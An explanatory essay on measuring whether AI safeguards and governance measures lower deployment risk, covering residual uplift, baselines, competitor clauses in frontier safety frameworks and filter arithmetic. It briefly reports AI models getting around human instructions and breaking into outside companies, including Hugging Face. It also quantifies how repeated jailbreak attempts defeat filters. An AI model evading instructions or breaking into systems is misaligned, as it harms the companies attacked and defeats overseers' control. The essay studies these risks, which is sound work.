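# How to judge whether an AI safety mechanism reduces deployment risk

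## What it means for a safety mechanism to change risk

An AI safety mechanism is any technical safeguard or governance measure that its proponents say lowers the risk from an AI system. Technical safeguards include training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen the traffic between user and model, and routines for banning accounts. Governance measures, such as company policies, audits, reporting duties and laws, act on the people and organisations around the system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed mitigations from 13 policy and research documents. It defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", but it did not test whether the proposals worked.

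Deployment risk is the expected harm, over a stated period, from putting a system into use inside or outside the company that built it. "Expected" is used in the statistical sense, so a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that costs $1 billion counts as $1 million a year. A mechanism changes deployment risk if the expected harm would be different without it. Test scores are at best an indirect sign of such a change. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm.

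A risk pathway is a specific sequence of steps from a system's use to a specific harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) outlines one in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to find small firms to target, write malicious code and compose convincing messages, and then holds the firms' data to ransom. AI assistance cuts the time and skill each step takes, so the group attacks more often and succeeds more often. A safety mechanism can act at any step, including steps that involve no AI, such as the firms' own backups.

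### The mitigation effect and the residual uplift

Measuring what a mechanism does on a pathway takes an estimate of the risk in three situations. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set them out for a hypothetical AI assistant. Write R(none) for the risk if the developer does not deploy the assistant at all. Pre-mitigation risk, R(pre), is the risk if the developer deploys it without the mechanism, and post-mitigation risk, R(post), is the risk if the developer deploys it with the mechanism in place. Two differences follow:

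mitigation effect = R(pre) − R(post)

residual uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The mitigation effect is the risk that the mechanism removes, and the residual uplift is the risk that the deployment still adds. Their sum is R(pre) − R(none), the risk that an unprotected deployment would have added.

Suppose a pathway causes $10 million of expected harm a year without deployment, $110 million with an unprotected deployment and $40 million with a protected one. The mitigation effect is $70 million and the residual uplift is $30 million. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguard removes 70% of the added risk, and a critic could just as truthfully report that the deployment quadruples the harm. The mitigation effect helps determine whether the mechanism is worth having, while the decision to deploy depends on the residual uplift, weighed against the benefits. If a weak model adds almost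 no risk to begin with, its uplift is tiny and even an excellent safeguard has almost no effect.

Risk managers' similar-sounding term "residual risk" adds to the confusion. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST defines it as the risk that remains after treatment. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that this risk is acceptable. Residual risk is R(post), the $40 million, and it includes harm that would have happened anyway. *Belief at Risk* (2026) computes it by multiplying the original risk by one minus the control's effectiveness. In its example, unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after a human approval step is added, an effectiveness of 80%. This calculation is right only if nothing else changed between the two counts, and it doesn't show how many such actions would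 have occurred had nobody deployed the system.

R(none) is the hardest of these figures to determine because it depends on the choice of baseline, the state of the world to which the deployment is compared. R(pre) also needs care, because the effect of one safeguard depends on which others are already running. A second filter that catches the same requests as the first has a small effect, however well it scores alone.

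### Six conditions

A safety mechanism lowers risk only if it meets six conditions. It must act on a significant pathway to harm, be in operation, and withstand people or systems that try to defeat it. The harm must not be able to occur by another route, the protection must last, and the side effects must not cancel the gain. Strength on five of these conditions does little to make up for failure on the other.

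Many of the 831 proposals in the MIT AI Risk Initiative survey are hard to assess because the source documents did not specify which type of risk they addressed, which leaves the pathway unclear. Where the pathway is clear, evaluators still need to estimate how much it contributes to risk. Yu and colleagues took published refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and multiplied the share of prompts that got past refusal by how common each type of request is in a collection of real conversations. The model refused similar shares of test prompts on self-harm (97.8%) and on hate and toxicity (95.1%), but the estimated exposure was about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate and toxicity. Neither estimate accounts for how bad a failure would be.

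An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that developers who each reduce the hazards in their own component may together fail to reduce harm, because harm comes from the way technology, people and institutions interact. It gives Hurricane Katrina as a comparison. The response to the levee failure was a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay grants that some work on models appears helpful, but its argument implies that showing a mechanism reduces a hazard does not by itself show that it reduces harm.

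A mechanism is in operation only if it is switched on and connected to something that acts. A monitor that flags a dangerous session lowers risk if a person or a program then cuts the session off; otherwise it only produces a log. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and that documentation does not reduce risk directly. They also cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

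Unlike most safety engineering, safeguards against misuse face an opponent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore advises developers to specify the threat actors they have in mind when they state what a safeguard must do. The opponent may also be the model itself. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI models got around human instructions, including break-ins at outside companies during security tests.

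Even if no one defeats a safeguard, it may only send people to other models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the testing organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards' robustness varies substantially between providers. People can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts these models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability, and their original developers cannot control what users do with them.

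Safeguards also become less effective after release, because far more people look for ways around them and those who find one may share it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer keep testing throughout the deployment and allow itself one month to fix a problem. The AI Security Institute classes such measures as "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep other safeguards effective.

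Side effects are the condition that developers most easily overlook. An overly strict filter obstructs legitimate work and can weaken defences, for example when a security team cannot get help analysing an attack. False assurance can do more harm. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile mitigations can lead to "unjustified confidence" and to deployment decisions that the real reduction in risk does not support. In the example above, suppose the developer would never have released the system without the safeguard. Adding the safeguard then leads to a release that raises expected harm from $10 million to $40 million, even though its mitigation effect is $70 million.

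### A pledge to pause

The conditions apply to governance measures as much as to software. In a pledge to pause, for example, a developer promises to stop training or releasing models if a stated danger appears before adequate safeguards do. The pledge addresses risks from future models but not from those already in use. It is in operation only once the trigger has been met and the company has stopped. Commercial pressure and the temptation to reinterpret the trigger can undermine it. Rivals who continue could still create the danger, and the company can withdraw the promise.

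Events at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how much these details matter. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a six-week delay that Amodei called proactive and not a response to a particular risk. The company chose this delay without a trigger requiring it. In the same essay, according to KTVU, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

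The delay is already in effect, unlike a promise, but it is partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The effect on rivals is uncertain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace in September, but that does not mean they will match the delay. If a competitor trains through the same six weeks, models of that strength may arrive at about the same date.

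A delay alone postpones harm without removing it. Anthropic's delay may do more. Scripps News reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. How much the delay reduces risk depends on how much safer the January model is than the November one would have been, and the length of the pause is a poor guide to that.

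### A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests

A classifier that blocks harmful requests looks easier to assess because its performance can be given as a percentage of harmful requests blocked, say 95%. It acts on pathways to harm in which someone needs a model's answers, provided that the developer runs it on every product that gives people access to the model.

Each try then has a 5% chance of getting through, and a person set on doing harm has little reason to give up after one. If tries are independent, the chance that the filter blocks all of 20 tries is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so it stops about 36% of people who try 20 times and the other 64% get an answer. If half of those it stops can find the same help elsewhere, the filter keeps only about 18% from getting help. If one answer is enough to do harm, and harm rises in proportion to the number of people who get help, the filter reduces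 harm by about 18%, even though it blocks 95% of tries.

In general, with a block rate b, k independent tries and a share s of people who have an equally good alternative, harm falls by b^k × (1 − s). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that an attacker's 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The imaginary filter in the example is a fair one. It would let through 40% of people in ten tries, while Bengio and colleagues report that, for models released up to July 2025, skilled attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, the planting of inputs that get round a model's safeguards.

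The example also shows how the mitigation effect differs from residual uplift. If the harm from an unprotected deployment is 100, the harm with no deployment is 50, because half of the people have another source. With the filter, the harm is 82, of which 64 comes from people who get through and 18 from people who go elsewhere. The mitigation effect is therefore 18 (100 − 82), and the residual uplift is 32 (82 − 50). If 90% of people have an alternative, the effect drops to about 4 and the uplift to about 6, although the filter works just as well. A developer judged by residual uplift can thus look safer because its competitors are careless. *Frontier safety frameworks*, the policies in which developers set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, sometimes take competitors' models into account in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's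 framework, which treats a deployment as "less likely to materially increase risk" if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and it can fail in either direction.

| Case (average block rate 95% unless stated) | People stopped | Fall in harm if half of them find help elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent tries | 36% | 18% |
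| 20 tries, fully correlated | 95% | 48% |
| 20 tries; half of people face a 99% filter, half a 91% one | 48% | 24% |
| 20 tries; block rate drops to 90% after the tenth | 21% | 10% |
| Ban after five blocked requests, no new account possible | 77% | 39% |
| 20 tries; each blocked request carries a 10% chance of a ban | 67% | 34% |
| 20 tries against two independent 95% filters | 95% | 48% |

Tries are correlated when whatever defeats the first also defeats the next, as when a person keeps asking for the same thing in slightly different words. In the extreme case, anyone the filter stops once will be stopped every time, so trying again gains nothing. Differences between people also make repetition less effective, since the filter reliably stops some people and the rest would have got through anyway. Learning makes repetition more effective, because a person who changes approach after each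 refusal is more likely to get through on the tenth try than on the first. Correlation between people is worse still. If one person finds a reliable way through and publishes it, everyone's next try succeeds, and the risk has to be recalculated with a block rate near zero.

Bans help because they limit the number of tries. Even if only one blocked request in ten leads to a ban, the share of people stopped nearly doubles. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) builds a general model in which attackers risk discovery while they work on a defence, and the defender can make repairs after catching one. The gain disappears if new accounts are easy to open, because four accounts with five tries each give an attacker 20 tries again. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure bans separately. In the main test they ban no one, but they add the time needed to get a replacement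 account to each tester's total. A second team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks. They then compare the total with how long people are willing to spend; the full calculation integrates over all would-be attackers.

The last row of the table supports layering safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues describe as developers' current strategy. Two filters that fail independently offset nearly all the harm that 20 tries add. But they don't stop people from switching to another provider, and if half can do so, no filter can reduce harm by more than 50%. That half is an invented figure. For a model well ahead of every alternative, the true share could be close to zero, and the reduction in harm would then depend almost entirely on the filter's quality.

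### Which evidence bears on which condition

No single method tests all six conditions. Risk models and expert forecasts estimate how much harm comes through each pathway, and so which pathways matter. Counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what people would do without the system or the mechanism, helps assess the other routes they might take. Adversarial tests, in which a *red team* tries to make a mechanism fail, measure how well it withstands attack. In the filter example, these tests supply the 95% figure and some information about the 20 tries, but they don't show where people go after the filter stops them.

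Randomised trials compare people who have a system or safeguard with people who do not, so they give the clearest evidence of how much help a model gives and of side effects such as lost legitimate use. Incident records and usage data from deployed systems provide evidence about a mechanism's operation and durability, but they don't capture the harm it prevented. For pledges, audits and laws, the equivalent evidence is whether companies kept their promises once doing so went against their interests. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, combine these kinds of evidence, and external reviewers check them for conditions the developer has assumed but not shown to hold. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform in the real world, partly because developers release new models faster than anyone can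 study the old ones under realistic conditions.

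## Counterfactual reasoning and the choice of baseline

To calculate residual uplift, an analyst compares a world with the deployment to one without it, and must decide what else the second world contains. Suppose one kind of fraud would cost $10 million a year with no AI, $12 million with the AI of 2023, $36 million with the models already on the market, and $40 million once a new model joins them. The new model adds $30 million, $28 million or $4 million, depending on which of the first three scenarios is the baseline. All three figures are calculated correctly, so a developer that may choose its baseline has some control over the result.

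*Marginal risk* is the risk with a deployment minus the risk under a chosen baseline. A safeguard's effect also depends on what alternatives people have, so a filter that blocks 95% of attempts reduces risk less when more people have another source.

### The baselines in use

The most distant baseline is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with estimates for each step of a scenario in which nobody uses a language model. The estimates draw on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and at least one expert in the field reviews each scenario. The marginal risk is the risk that language models add to this baseline. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, because they require AI.

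Developers' policies tend to set the baseline at a fixed date instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, defines one of its weapons thresholds against a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so help of that quality may count as background in Anthropic's comparison but as added risk in OpenAI's.

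Other baselines change over time, such as a company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list both in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, separates baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023 technology, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of frontier safety policies found that developers are inconsistent in specifying which they use.

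When an AI system takes over an existing task, the obvious baseline is the process it replaces. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators often lack the true outcomes needed to score either one, and that people consider many long-standing processes safe by convention. A comparison can then show that the new system is no worse than the old one without showing that either is safe.

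Every baseline has drawbacks. A baseline fixed at a past date, such as 2021, gets harder to use each year because nobody can observe what criminals and defenders would be doing today with only the tools of that time. Analysts can observe the present market much more easily, but that baseline changes with every release.

### Ten small steps

Suppose the risk on some pathway starts at 100 units and each of ten successive releases raises it by 10%. Every developer that compares its model with the previous one reports a 10% increase, but after the tenth release the risk is 100 × 1.1^10, or about 259 units, which is 2.6 times its starting level. The main worry in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* is that each model appears incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

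A percentage increase doesn't show how much risk was added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, a rule that no release may add more than 15 units would stop the sixth, which adds 16. But a developer could split each release into two steps of 4.9%, so that even the last step would add only 12. Because a limit on each step doesn't cap the total, a regulator or developer who wants to control the total has to measure from a fixed point. The total is the same whether one company takes all ten steps or ten companies take one each.

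The example assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases. If defenders cut it by 10% after each release, the total ends at about 90, slightly below where it began. Small increases may therefore not accumulate, but nobody can tell whether they do without an estimate of the total. A moving baseline allows developers to leave that estimate out.

### Five models without safeguards

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and any one model is enough for everyone who wants to do harm. Expected harm is 100 units. If one company adds a perfect safeguard, attackers move to the other four models and expected harm stays at 100. If all five companies add perfect safeguards, it falls to zero.

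Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own safeguard would change nothing. The five reported effects add up to zero, although the joint effect is 100. Once all five models have safeguards, the opposite error appears. Removing any one safeguard would bring back the full 100, so each company could claim to be preventing 100, for a total of 500.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids both errors. A company's Shapley value is the fall in harm when it adds its safeguard, averaged over every order in which the companies could act. Five companies can act in 120 orders, and each company comes last in 24 of them. Harm falls only when the last company acts, so each company's average is 100 × 24/120, or 20, and the five shares add up to 100.

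A share of 20 means that the company's safeguard is a necessary part of something valuable, even though the safeguard still achieves nothing when the company acts alone. If each safeguard costs 10, all five cost 50 and remove 100, so the companies should adopt them together, but a company that goes first and alone spends 10 for no benefit. People need the share to divide costs, blame or legal duties, and the counterfactual to forecast the result of a single decision.

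Some courts already reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill whatever precautions that operator took. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

The "it changes nothing" result holds more for some kinds of harm than for others. In the table, each model is assumed to have a fifth of the users.

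| Kind of harm from five unprotected models | Fall if one company acts | Fall if all five act | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse; everyone switches freely | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Misuse; one person in five never switches | 4% | 100% | 20% |
| Accidents, in proportion to the number of users | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Loss of control; separate 1% chance for each model | about 20% | 100% | 20% |

For accidents, such as bad health advice, nobody switches models in search of the harm, so one company's safeguard protects its own users whatever other companies do. Similarly, in the loss-of-control row, one company's safeguard reduces the number of independent 1% chances from five to four, which lowers the total risk from 4.9% to 3.9%. A single safeguard is useless only against deliberate misuse when attackers can easily switch models. Williams and colleagues doubt that even misuse fits that description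 perfectly. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it awkward to switch, or may gain from using two models with different strengths.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a frontier safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. These frameworks vary a good deal in their wording and in how much freedom they give the company.

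The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

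A less conspicuous provision of the same document may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety advisory group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". As written, this provision does not require an announcement. OpenAI thus compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to assign its biological risk tier, but takes other companies' models into account when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient.

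OpenAI is now revising the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gave two reasons for a broader approach: OpenAI's own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the highest threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced changes to monitoring, alignment and containment but did not mention the competitor clause.

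Anthropic changed its own clause more fundamentally. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 it dropped the underlying commitment to keep its models' risk at acceptable levels whatever others did. It now publishes a list of measures it plans to take regardless of competitors, and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It has also added "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

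Anthropic used to promise the stricter standard unless a rival fell short, but now promises it only if rivals meet it. As a result, when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the more ambitious safeguards are now optional, whereas under the old wording the safeguards stayed in place.

People close to the policy disagree about how much this change matters. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that going from an unconditional to a conditional policy is "of course massive". Karnofsky is right about what the old policy said, but published commitments are useful mainly because they let outsiders predict what a developer will do, and the old policy supported a different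 prediction from the new one.

The other companies' clauses are shorter. In the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind may relax the security around a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asks whether it gives material help beyond what is publicly available. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading of Meta's test, none of the five models in the example above would count as critical, even though together they cause all of the harm.

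To use such a clause properly, a company has to judge correctly that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave total risk about the same. A company that is 80% sure of each, with independent errors, is right about all three only 51% of the time. Even 80% may be too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Williams and colleagues note that companies know even less about their competitors' models and keep some safeguards confidential.

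### The case for marginal risk, and the objections

The case for judging safeguards by marginal risk starts from the fact that they cost money and get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company that spends on this scale to withhold something anyone can get elsewhere makes nobody safer, and could have spent the money on protection against a danger that only its own model poses. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

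Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so estimates of their absolute probability are poor. An analyst can often compare two systems without knowing the true risk of either.

Transport regulators in Europe already rely on comparisons of this kind. Under a French principle called GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. GAMAB only partly resembles a competitor clause. Under GAMAB standards can only rise, whereas a competitor clause allows a company to move towards the standard of whoever has the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept less safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

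Critics object that the argument excuses every company at once. In the five-model example, all five companies can use it correctly, and all of the harm remains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer gives less protection against this than defenders of such conditions might claim. If the industry norm is a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and one company releases a comparable model with a filter that blocks 10%, OpenAI could keep its promise with a filter that blocks 11%. The main restraint is the condition that total risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

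A further objection is that marginal reasoning discourages coordination, because a company that has already relaxed its safeguards has less reason to ask for common rules and less credibility when it does. But in the five-model example, marginal reasoning also supports keeping safeguards once all five companies have them, since any company that removed its own would bring back all of the harm. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which everyone does best by acting together but nobody wants to act alone. Conditional promises suit such problems well, and Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments are promises of this kind. They work only if each company can check what the others are doing, which developers currently cannot do reliably, and if they take effect before the companies have settled into operating without safeguards.

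The objections therefore apply far more to the competitor baseline than to marginal risk in general. A developer can use a counterfactual to predict whether a particular safeguard will help and still judge its model's danger against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers disclose which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer that did both could skip a useless safeguard without presenting the situation as safe.

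### Substitution by open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can still repair a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases one-directional. Each release permanently raises the risk already included in a post-AI baseline.

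A safeguard on a closed model thus has its full effect until an open model catches up on the same pathway. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year, and Tse and colleagues now describe the capabilities of open-weight models as increasingly at the frontier. The longer the gap, the more harm the safeguard prevents. If an unprotected closed model would cause 10 units of harm a month, and everyone moves to an open equivalent the day one appears, a perfect safeguard prevents 120 units when the gap is twelve months and 40 when it is four. The delay can reduce harm further if defenders use it, for instance to repair the software flaws that the new model can find.

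The gap in general capability between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap in the skill that a particular attack requires. An open model may match the closed ones at everyday programming and still trail in that skill, or the reverse. Not every attacker can switch to an open model, either. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. A closed model's safeguard may therefore do little against a state-backed team but a lot against one person with a laptop, at least until someone distributes a modified open model that is easy to use.

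The right baseline for releasing an open model is the help that people who might misuse it can actually get. A closed model may score higher on tests, but its safeguards refuse some of these people's requests, so a comparison with its full capability can understate the risk of the open release. Without the right baseline, closed developers can cite open models as a reason to relax their safeguards while open developers cite closed models as a reason to release, and each decision strengthens the other's argument.

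Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the capability levels that trigger extra caution more conservatively for open models, because no later safeguard will catch a mistake. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies count open models in the baseline when they decide how well to secure their own models, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

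### Risk compensation

A safeguard can also change what the developer does next, which the examples so far have ignored. *Risk compensation* is a change in behaviour that offsets some of the protection a safety measure provides. Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm per user by 60% and the developer, reassured, doubles the number of users. Total harm falls by only 20%. With two and a half times as many users, total harm is back to its original level, even though the safeguard still cuts the harm per user by 60%.

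The best-known evidence on risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, comes from driving. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, so that fewer drivers died but more pedestrians did, with almost no net gain. Later work has not supported an effect of that size. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws across US states and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed. They found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which they would have expected if people had driven more dangerously. Compensation can happen, but it would be wrong to assume that it cancels the benefit of a safety measure.

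Developers differ from drivers in ways that could make compensation stronger. A reckless driver risks his own life, whereas most of the harm from a misused model falls on strangers and the income from a wider release goes to the company. Developers also deliberately tie releases to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a High level of dangerous capability may go on sale only once its safeguards are sufficient, so a better safeguard leads directly to a release that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new requirements slow the pace of releases and give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Which of these effects changes risk more is an empirical question that the company's account doesn't settle.

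Compensation, in which a developer releases a system more widely because it has a safeguard, isn't always a loss, since wider release brings benefits as well as harm. To account for it, an evaluator should compare what the developer released, to whom and when, with what it would have released without the safeguard. Internal release plans written before the safeguard was ready would be good evidence of what the developer would have done, but test results from the finished system would provide almost none.

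Governance measures can also change behaviour in unhelpful ways. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave the company a reason not to declare that its models had reached a higher capability threshold. Reaching that threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

A modest safeguard might also weaken public support for stronger measures. The closest evidence is from climate policy, where *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The drop disappeared when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and told participants how little the mild measure would achieve.

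These were stated preferences about an unfamiliar choice, and nobody knows whether they carry over to AI, where voters and legislators have had much less time to form a view. Developers' own conduct is mixed evidence, since Anthropic pairs its voluntary policy with a call for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. If the climate result does carry over, it suggests that a company announcing a safeguard should, as an easy precaution, publish an estimate of how much risk the safeguard removes, even when the estimate is small.

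## Risk models and expert forecasts

To estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, developers have to work mostly from test results, such as the share of expert questions a model answers correctly or the time a red team needs to get past a filter. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer can't set a pass mark for a safeguard test without knowing what level of risk each score corresponds to.

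A *risk model* splits a pathway to harm into quantities, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and combines them into an estimate of expected harm. *Expert elicitation*, the structured collection of numerical judgements from specialists, can estimate that harm directly, without a model. In practice, experts also have to estimate most of the quantities in risk models, because nobody has measured them.

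### An uplift model for misuse

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case contains the most explicit model of a safeguard's effect. Its hypothetical developer is worried that novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, might use an AI assistant to attempt large-scale harm. The model describes the risk in terms of how long novices will keep trying, how likely they are to succeed in that time, and how much of that time the safeguards use up.

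| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| T, with density f(t) | Time an attacker will spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
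| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red-team tests |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with a protected assistant | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

In each situation the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the matching success curve in place of p. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, with each length of attempt weighted by how common it is. The model's output is U = R(post) − R(none), the residual uplift.

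The safeguards enter through one further equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker using an unprotected assistant takes r/Q units of time to get answers to r requests. Getting the same answers from a protected assistant takes an extra E(r). The safeguards therefore shift the success curve to the right without changing its height, so attackers with limited patience give up at a lower point on the curve.

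The paper's formula for R(none) has p_pre under the integral, which must be a misprint. Clymer and colleagues define p_none for this case. With p_pre, U would equal R(post) − R(pre), the negative of the mitigation effect, and every working safeguard would make the uplift appear negative.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, and half of the attempts last 6 weeks while the other half last 12 weeks. After t weeks, the chance of success is t/1200 without the assistant and t/300 with an assistant that has no safeguards. If the assistant has safeguards, a novice needs 4 weeks to get past them, regardless of how much help the novice wants afterwards.

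Without the assistant, each of the year's five 6-week attempts has a 0.5% chance of success and each of the five 12-week attempts has a 1% chance, so the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.075 a year. An assistant without safeguards makes both chances four times as high, which raises the total to 0.30. Safeguards cut attackers' use of the assistant from 6 weeks to 2 and from 12 weeks to 8, so the total falls to 5 × 2/300 + 5 × 8/300 = 0.167. The safeguards therefore prevent 0.133 expected successes a year, but deployment still adds 0.092 compared with having no assistant. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the mitigation effect is $133 million a year and the residual uplift is $92 million.

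| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Successes a year | Removed by the safeguards | Still added by the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Half a week | 0.283 | 0.017 | 0.208 |
| 4 weeks | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.092 |
| 8 weeks | 0.092 | 0.208 | 0.017 |
| 9 weeks | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0 |

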